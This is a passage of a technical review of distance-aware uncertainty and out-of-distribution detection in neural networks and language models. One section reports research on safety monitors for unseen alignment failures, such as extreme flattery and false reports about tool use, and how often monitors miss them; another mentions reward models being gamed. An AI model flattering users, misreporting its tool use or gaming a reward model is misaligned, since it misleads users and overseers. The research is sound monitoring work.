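The proven bound on the Lipschitz constant of distance-based attention still grows slowly with the length of the text. For single-number tokens and unit weights, it is about 19 for a thousand tokens and 43 for a million. The proof that a residual block preserves distances requires its branch to have a Lipschitz constant below 1, so one also has to divide the attention output by the bound.

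Kim and colleagues tested how these changes affect performance on a small language model that predicts text one character at a time. Distance-based attention with separate matrices did about as well as ordinary attention, and sharing the matrix made it slightly worse. Dividing by the bound raised the test loss of a two-layer model from 1.168 to 1.246, compared with 1.061 for ordinary attention. Adding layers made up most of the difference. The bounded model's best loss was 1.029 with 16 layers, compared with 1.017 for ordinary attention with eight.

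In practice, the inputs to attention are usually bounded, because most transformers apply layer normalisation first. This rescales a vector of 768 features to a length of about 28, apart from learned scale factors. On bounded inputs, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. The known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), and Kim and colleagues warn that a finite constant may be too large to be useful. Layer normalisation can also stretch distances, because it divides by the standard deviation of the features. When the features are nearly equal, it can stretch small differences up to 316-fold, even with the common safeguard of adding 0.00001 to the variance.

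### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers whose Lipschitz constants stay below a known bound throughout training. They removed layer normalisation, divided the dot products in attention by a larger number than usual, and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also replaced the usual residual block x + g(x) with a weighted average,

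((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) g(x)

where N is the number of layers. The table gives results for models with 145 million parameters trained on web text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Largest hidden value observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Tightest limit | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
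| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Loosest limit | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with the loosest limit matched the ordinary transformer, but it trained on four times as much text, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful guarantee. That bound is probably far too pessimistic, since it combines the worst case of every layer and the model's hidden values stayed small. A smaller, three-layer model trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and reached a lower loss than a public baseline, though the baseline may not have been well tuned.

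These are upper bounds, and distance awareness also needs a lower bound. The weighted average provides one if g never stretches distances, because each block then keeps at least (N − 2)/N of any distance. Twelve such blocks keep at least 11 per cent, a mild distortion compared with what the usual limits on image networks allow. But this guarantee requires limits as strict as those of the 21.2 per cent model. Newhouse and colleagues did not test whether their transformers recognise unfamiliar text.

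### Requests outside a chatbot's 150 services

SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process output layer, has a clear result on text. Liu and colleagues applied it to BERT, a transformer pre-trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned the model to assign requests to one of 150 services, with 150 training sentences for each. They then tested whether the model's uncertainty could be used to identify 1,500 requests that fitted none of the services.

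| Network | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 96.5 | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 95.4 | 0.037 | 0.922 |
| GP layer only | 95.9 | 0.075 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 96.6 | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1 | 0.021 | 0.938 |
| Ensemble of plain networks | 97.5 | 0.013 | 0.964 |

Both parts of SNGP improve detection here, and their combined gain is roughly the sum of their separate gains, whereas spectral normalisation contributed nothing to detection on CIFAR-10. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of valid requests would also accept about 44 per cent of invalid ones with plain BERT and 16 per cent with SNGP. SNGP's lead over the ensemble is smaller than the variation between runs, but it needs only one network.

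The way people apply SNGP to transformers makes it doubtful that distance preservation explains this result. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) follows the BERT version of SNGP and normalises just one linear layer, in the last block of a language model. A limit on one layer near the output cannot stop the attention layers before it from mapping different sentences to the same features. Pre-training may matter more. BERT learned to represent many kinds of text before fine-tuning, so it may keep differences that a network trained only on the 150 services would discard. Pearce and colleagues saw something similar with images, where a pre-trained network lost hardly any detection accuracy to feature overlap.

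### Distances in text generators

Unlike a classifier, which has a fixed list of classes, a summariser or translator can produce any text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, measured distances in such models. They fine-tuned a transformer to summarise BBC news articles, averaged its final hidden vectors over the tokens of each text, and fitted a Gaussian to the averages for the training summaries. For a new article, they computed the Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian to the average for the model's summary. The relative version subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to summaries the model generated from general web pages.

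They compared these scores with perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own output, averaged over tokens. The table gives the AUROC for recognising texts from other sources.

| Source of the unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
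| Stories on Reddit | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity was worse than guessing at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model assigned higher probability to its summaries of them than to its summaries of BBC articles. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A simple classifier trained to separate BBC news from web text detected CNN and Daily Mail articles slightly better than the distances did, but its scores for other news and for dialogues largely overlapped. The relative distance placed other news between BBC news and the dialogues, as a distance-aware score should.

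Ren and colleagues then asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four sources. They compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and about 0 when they are unrelated. For BBC articles alone, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity, 0.053 for the summary's distance and 0.015 for the article's distance. When they pooled all four sources, the summary's distance had the highest correlation of the three, 0.385, and adding its percentile rank to perplexity's raised the correlation to 0.415.

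So distance separates the kinds of text the model summarises well from those it summarises badly, but among familiar articles it barely predicts which summaries are good.

### What counts as the training data?

The summariser had a well-defined reference set, the BBC articles. A general-purpose language model is trained on much of the web, then on examples of instructions and on people's preferences. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) argues against using the pre-training text as a reference because it is enormous and usually not public, and because the model may perform badly on parts of it. Even an exact measure of closeness to that text would therefore not show whether the model could answer a question correctly.

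When they averaged the token vectors in each answer and computed a single distance from that average, as Ren and colleagues had, the scores were mostly no better than random at identifying bad answers from two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They made three changes. First, they fitted the Gaussian only to tokens from answers that were correct or of sufficient quality. Second, they computed a distance for each token and then averaged the distances. Third, they did this at every layer and trained a linear regression to predict answer quality from the averaged distances and the probability of the answer.

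The table gives prediction–rejection ratios for the 8-billion-parameter model. The ratio measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises when the most uncertain answers are rejected first. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for rejection in a perfect order.

| Score | Medical questions (MedQUAD) | Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Science questions (SciQ) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
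|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.356 | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.405 |
| Regression trained on the same dataset | 0.575 | 0.353 | 0.542 | 0.816 |
| Regression trained on other datasets | 0.304 | 0.122 | 0.598 | 0.681 |

The regression beat the answer's probability on three of the four datasets when trained and tested on the same dataset, but did worse than it on two of the four when trained on other datasets. A second way of combining the two signals transferred better, scoring 0.283 on TruthfulQA and 0.770 on MMLU after training on other datasets. The regression added less than 8 per cent to the running time, while methods that sample several answers added at least 315 per cent.

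The regression learns which distances are typical of good and bad answers, so it succeeds partly because it is a supervised detector. The distances are measured from a set of correct answers, so they no longer show how far an input is from the model's training data. The detector also has its own training data, and it becomes less reliable on inputs away from that data.

### Familiar text can be false

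Plain distance scores did worse in a larger test in 2026. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 ways of estimating uncertainty on four tasks and three small models from 2023. They checked whether higher uncertainty went with hallucination, meaning text that the source document or the model's expected knowledge does not support. The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. The probability of the answer, a much simpler score, was among the best on average.

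They suggest that a hallucinated answer need not be unusual, because the same model produces both it and the correct answers. "The treaty was signed in 1921" and "The treaty was signed in 1931" have the same form, and the wrong date doesn't necessarily make the sentence less like ordinary text. A popular misconception may even be closer to the training text than the correct answer, because people have written it more often.

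Familiarity is also misleading in two of the tasks. In one, the model answers from a document, and Agnimo and colleagues count a true statement as a hallucination if the document does not support it. The same sentence can then be right for one document and wrong for another, so its distance from typical text cannot determine whether it is a hallucination. In the other, the model should decline to answer questions about things that do not exist, but these questions can look exactly like real ones.

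For one model answering from documents, counting the tokens in the answer gave an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 scores, because longer answers contained more unsupported statements. The three models are small and old by current standards, so the ranking may differ for newer ones, but the reason a false answer can look familiar does not depend on model size.

### Safety classifiers and reward models

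Distance is more useful when a model has learned a narrow task from a known dataset. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, fine-tuned language models to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They kept seven kinds of unsafe behaviour out of the fine-tuning data, including extreme flattery and false reports about the use of software tools, and tested whether the classifiers caught them. The pre-training data probably included similar text, but Feng and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning data are still the relevant reference because a classifier learns from them what counts as unsafe.

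Adding a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the classifier's score raised the average share of new failures caught from 38.8 to 44.8 per cent for a model with 9 billion parameters. The threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations. An ensemble of five classifiers caught only 37.1 per cent because its members nearly always agreed. But for false reports about missing tools, adding the distance raised the share caught only from 0.6 to 2.7 per cent.

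Feature collapse probably explains part of this. The hidden vectors of familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Some of the new failures fell on the same line, and the distance added little information about them. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network had discarded distinctions its fine-tuning data did not require, as image classifiers do.

The distance score also raised false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text. The combined score flagged 98.4 per cent of safe conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian reduced this to 7.6 per cent without lowering the share of failures caught. Once a developer notices a false alarm like this, they can therefore correct it with few examples.

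The evidence from reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, is mixed. A language model can learn to earn high scores with responses that people would not prefer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model with compressed features and found that such responses were unusually far, in Mahalanobis distance, from those the language model gave before it was trained with the reward model.

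*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) varied a setting that controls how closely a language model must stay to its starting point during training. At higher settings, the responses moved closer to the reward model's training data, but an ensemble of reward models disagreed about them more, the opposite of what one would expect from distance awareness. The paper attributes the disagreement to a lack of variety in the responses. Its measure of distance may also contribute, because it compares each response with the mean of a sample of training examples. An input can be close to the mean of the data and still have no training examples near it, as with the empty midpoint between the two clusters.

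## Should confidence always fall with distance from the data?

A safety classifier's distance score flagged Swahili conversations that were harmless but unlike its fine-tuning data. A distance-aware model would be unsure about all such inputs, including those it would classify correctly. Liu and colleagues defend this caution with a decision-theoretic argument that treats prediction as a game against an adversary who controls whatever the training data do not determine.

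### The worst-case argument

Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Every input lies either inside the training domain or outside it. The training data show how labels depend on inputs inside the domain and reveal nothing about labels outside it.
2. A strictly proper scoring rule should measure the quality of predictions. Under such a rule, only the true probabilities have the lowest expected loss.
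3. The labels outside could follow any pattern, so even unlimited data from inside the domain would not allow anyone to minimise the average loss over all inputs. It is more prudent to minimise the loss under the worst possible pattern.
4. Outside the domain, the prediction that does this gives every class the same probability. Inside, it is the prediction the model has learned.
5. A model therefore needs to estimate how likely an input is to lie inside the domain, which requires a good notion of the input's distance from the training data.

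The log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. For two classes, the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of class A and the outcome, coded as 1 for A and 0 for B. Suppose an input lies outside the domain and the adversary can make either label correct.

| Predicted probability of A | Brier loss if A is correct | Brier loss if B is correct | Worst Brier loss | Worst log loss |
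|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Any prediction other than 0.5 gives one label less than half the probability, and the adversary picks that label.

With K classes, the loss is the sum of squared differences over all classes, which equals Σpₖ² − 2pⱼ + 1 if class j is correct. The adversary picks the class with the smallest probability, which is at most 1/K, while Σpₖ² is at least 1/K. The worst loss is therefore at least 1 − 1/K, and only the uniform prediction achieves it. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a broad family of scoring rules that includes both losses.

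They combine the two cases in one formula:

p(y | x) = P(inside) · p_in(y | x) + P(outside) · 1/K

CCU and ProoD compute mixtures of the same form. But the proof treats the two domains separately, so it applies only when a model can determine with certainty whether an input lies inside the domain. When this is uncertain, the formula gives too much confidence. Suppose the learned prediction gives class A a probability of 0.99, and the input has a probability of 0.8 of lying inside the domain. The formula gives A a probability of 0.892. In the worst case, every outside input belongs to class B, so A's true probability is 0.8 × 0.99, or 0.792, and predicting 0.792 minimises the worst-case loss. If the input is equally likely to be inside or outside, the formula gives 0.745, but the best worst-case prediction is already 0.5.

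### What is known about unfamiliar inputs

Assuming an adversary is unrealistic for many unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that the uniform prediction is conservative. It suits a cancer prognosis, where the true disease might be a different cancer that needs completely different treatment. It is less suitable for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and shown a pickup truck from CIFAR-100, because the pickup resembles the trucks in CIFAR-10 and a non-uniform prediction is still sensible.

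Suppose a classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.99 for every vehicle in an unfamiliar group, and the label is right for 80 per cent of them. Its average Brier loss is 0.196, lower than the 0.25 of a model that always answers 0.5. The best constant answer is 0.8, with a loss of 0.16. The overconfident classifier beats the model that always answers 0.5 whenever its label is right for more than about three quarters of the group.

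For other inputs, none of the labels is right. Liu and colleagues give such an example, a chatbot for weather enquiries, although their proof assumes that the probabilities of the known classes add up to 1. Scoring both classes of a two-class model against a target of zero gives a loss of p² + (1 − p)², which is again lowest at p = 0.5. A softmax can then do no better than the uniform prediction, but a model like DUQ could, because it can give every class a low score.

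Some inputs differ from the training data but keep the same labels, such as noisy photographs, scans from another hospital, or typed instead of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues point out that people often want a model to handle these inputs, not merely flag them as different, and that training a model to be unsure can interfere with this. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to spread its predictions evenly across the classes when shown a collection of unrelated photographs. This improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10 per cent compared with ordinary training.

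### From the domain to distance

The proof establishes, without referring to distance, that a model should detect whether an input lies inside the domain. Liu and colleagues infer from this that the model needs a measure of distance, but any other way of recognising the domain would do as well.

The worst-case prediction does not satisfy their definition of distance awareness if one measures uncertainty by entropy. Two inputs inside the domain can be equally far from the training data while one is clear and the other ambiguous. The learned prediction should have low entropy for the first and high entropy for the second, so its entropy cannot depend on distance alone. Outside the domain, entropy is at its maximum everywhere and cannot rise with distance. The argument therefore supports low confidence outside the domain, but not a steady fall in confidence with distance.

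Distance is a good stand-in for the domain when the data become sparser with distance and the coordinates mean something. *ContraMap*, the method for mapping a robot's surroundings, adds random points spread evenly through space and trains a classifier to label them "uncertain". With as many random points as measurements, the ideal probability of that label at position x is

n / (n + q(x))

where n is the density of the random points and q(x) that of the measurements. The probability is 0.01 where measurements are 99 times as dense as random points, 0.5 where the densities are equal and 0.99 where random points are 99 times as dense. If q falls with distance from the data, the probability of "uncertain" rises.

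When the inputs are locations around a robot, the robot has not observed those far from every measurement, but a hidden spot just behind a table may still be close to measured points. With photographs, random points would be static, which looks nothing like a photograph of a new class, so a classifier trained on them could learn to recognise static without learning to recognise the new class.

### The dispute over the metric

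Liu and colleagues' definition requires a metric that reflects meaning, but spectral normalisation acts on ordinary distances, such as differences in pixel values. Their 2020 abstract refers to distance "in the input space", a phrase they left out of the 2022 abstract.

Two of the four reviewers of the 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues raised this issue in their published reviews. Reviewer 2, who was otherwise favourable, doubted that Euclidean distance is reasonable for images, which may lie on a manifold, a curved surface within pixel space. Two points on neighbouring turns of a spiral, for example, are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Reviewer 4 asked why distance from the data should decide uncertainty at all. This reviewer wrote that kernel methods have always been distance aware, while deep learning is powerful because it transforms the input space, which seems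 to contradict the aim of preserving distances in that space.

The meta-reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper agreed with Reviewer 4 that there is no reason to expect distances that ignore the manifold to be meaningful except between very similar inputs, and that the bounds from spectral normalisation seemed very loose. The meta-reviewer still thought the debate might make the paper worth publishing, and suspected that it contained "a very powerful algorithm with an unsatisfactory explanation". This view relied on experiments in which spectral normalisation seemed essential. The 2022 results undercut that judgement for photographs, but not for bacteria or chatbot requests.

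In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues answer the objection with distance distortion, the ratio of distance in meaning to distance on the surface, which varies from place to place. They prove that features track meaning despite this distortion, but the proof allows different constants for every pair of inputs, which weakens the result. Their appeal to data augmentation is more promising.

Researchers tested augmentation by adding AugMix's altered images to the training of a network with a GP output layer. They predicted a clear improvement if augmentation makes distances more meaningful. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 rose by 0.025, to 0.927. But the plain network gained slightly more from AugMix, 0.030, even though a plain output layer makes no use of distance from the data. Augmentation clearly improves the features, but the experiment doesn't show that more meaningful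 distances caused the gain in AUROC.

Another result from Liu and colleagues suggests that a network can preserve too much information about its inputs. On the same pair of datasets, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.891 with a plain network's features but only 0.742 with SNGP's. They suspect that networks with a GP layer keep information about backgrounds, which distorts the distance. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which discounts the directions that carry this information, raised SNGP's AUROC to 0.899. For text, they left BERT's transformer blocks unconstrained because they judged that pre-training had already taught the blocks to preserve distances and that further constraints might do harm. In both cases the useful metric comes from what the network has learned about the data, as Reviewer 4 would expect.

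How well a learned metric detects unfamiliar inputs still depends on what those inputs are. Li and colleagues took features from four ImageNet models and kept only the directions that best separated familiar images from one unfamiliar collection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection did worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing which unfamiliar images to expect.

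### When a law reaches beyond the data

Distance from the training data can also be a misleading guide to confidence when those data determine the answer at a distant point. Rocha and colleagues demonstrate this with the function sin(x² + y²), which depends only on the radius, or distance from the origin. They trained networks on 1,200 points with radii between 1 and 2.2, all within a quarter circle, and tested them at radii from 2.2 to 4.

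A sine repeats whenever its argument grows by 2π. At a radius of 2.83 the argument is 8, and sin 8 equals sin 1.72, which the network has seen at a radius of 1.31. Anyone who knows the law can therefore answer from the training data. The bands of radii follow from the period:

| Radius | Do the law and the data determine the answer? |
|---|---|
| 2.20 to 2.70 | No |
| 2.70 to 3.34 | Yes |
| 3.34 to 3.68 | No |
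| 3.68 to 4.00 | Yes |

Of the test points, 56.3 per cent had determined answers. These points were farther from the data than the others, with a mean distance to the nearest training example of 1.16 against 0.82. Greater distance and greater ensemble disagreement both predicted that an answer was determined, the opposite of the expected relationship, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.67 respectively. A detector that abstains on the most distant points would therefore tend to abstain where an answer was available. The ensemble had large errors on both groups, but a search through simple formulas recovered the law and was correct to about 16 decimal places on the determined points.

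The size of the reversal depends on how far out the test points extend. If they had stopped at a radius of 3.68, the mean distances would have been about 0.83 and 0.79, so distance would have carried little information in either direction.

The data determine the remote answers only when combined with the assumption of a periodic law. The training points cover just 0.61 of one period, so they never show the function repeating, and many smooth functions match a sine over that range and then continue differently. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from the formulas available to the search, it returned a wrong formula. They accept that what the data determine depends on the hypotheses one allows, which also explains why their result doesn't contradict the worst-case argument. Liu and colleagues assume that labels outside the domain can follow any pattern, in which case the data determine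 no remote answer. That assumption is false if one has good grounds for a law. Caution was still the right response for an ordinary network that had not learned the law, because its predictions at these points were wrong.

Building known structure into a model also changes which inputs count as distant. In a second experiment, the correct answer depended only on the radius, and Rocha and colleagues built an ensemble that computed the radius exactly. Its error hardly changed at unseen angles, from 0.049 to 0.046, because rotating an input changed nothing the ensemble used. At unseen radii, its error was 4.88, twice that of an ordinary ensemble.

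### Unfamiliar features and unfamiliar sources

Li and colleagues object to any use of a classifier trained only on familiar classes to detect OOD inputs, because neither feature distance nor softmax output measures whether an input came from another source. Feature distance measures whether the features are atypical, and softmax output indicates which known label fits.

The first mismatch appeared in a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95 per cent of test images correctly, but gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. This is feature collapse again. Dogs are far from the training data only under a metric that separates them from cats, and the network had no reason to learn one.

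For larger models, they estimated the damage with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. The oracle still had an error above 5 per cent on a hard set of new classes, even with features from a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses the features, but it is a limit only for linear classifiers. A non-linear classifier might separate the images better.

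Label uncertainty fails in a different way, because a classifier should be unsure about some familiar images, such as ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On text, Li and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar pairs, it also accepted more than 95 per cent of pairs from SNLI, another collection. They count this as a failure, but SNLI has the same task and labels, so confidence may well be appropriate. Confidence is much harder to defend on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, but the model accepted more than 92 per cent of those pairs too.

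One criticism of epistemic uncertainty is that it disappears as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. An experiment with a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights confirmed the effect, as detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse with more data. The criticism holds for models with a fixed number of weights, such as SNGP, but not for an exact GP with a radial kernel.

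Some researchers argue that a detector should estimate the probability that an input comes from another source, which depends on the ratio between the input's densities under the two sources. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, likewise defend the likelihood ratio as a principle, not merely a repair for density scores. A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how this differs from measuring distance. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking them by value, with lower values treated as more familiar, gives 0.921, the best possible, even though it treats −10 as very familiar.

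However, the second ranking works only if one knows where the unfamiliar inputs lie. If they are centred at −2 instead, its AUROC falls to 0.079, while that of distance is still 0.855. Distance is safer when one doesn't know what to expect, which is the situation the worst-case argument describes. The alternative of adding an extra class for "anything else" can run into the same difficulty. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

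Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes a different fault, in how a benchmark was built, and calls the criticism complementary to it. One detector separated memos from other documents with an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The memos were labeled OOD but were in the training data, so a low novelty score was correct. After Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the models, the AUROC was 0.911. A gap like the one Li and colleagues found remained. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier with access to the OOD labels reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no unsupervised detector matched it. The gap was small on the memos, where the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937 and the supervised classifier 0.985.

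In other cases, the features seem to contain little information that would help detect OOD inputs. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Distance methods were the strongest family, but even when the best one was chosen for each of 264 settings, the average was only 0.553, and classifiers trained with OOD labels did no better. How much of this information the features contain also depends on training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained with different methods and found that accuracy was an unreliable guide to OOD detection. Many of the 21 detectors did worse on networks trained with non-standard methods.

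### Distance to the data or distance to the boundary?

Liu and colleagues regard distance to the decision boundary and distance to the training data as reasonable measures of uncertainty. They recommend distance to the boundary for finding ambiguous inputs when the test and training data come from the same source, and distance to the data when the source is likely to change and a bad mistake would do serious harm. SNGP's adjusted logits use both, since the mean reflects distance to the boundary and the variance reflects distance to the data.

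Whether confidence should fall with distance depends partly on the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier is right about 95 per cent of familiar inputs and every unfamiliar input belongs to none of its classes. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it makes about 50 mistakes on familiar inputs and 10 on unfamiliar ones. If 100 are unfamiliar, it makes about 45 and 100. In samples of bacteria, where most sequences can come from unknown classes, recognising unfamiliar inputs matters far more than resolving ambiguous ones.

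Distance awareness may matter less when unfamiliar inputs still belong to the known classes, as roads did in the darkened driving simulator. In that test, the entropy of an ordinary softmax predicted mistakes about as well as SNGP did.
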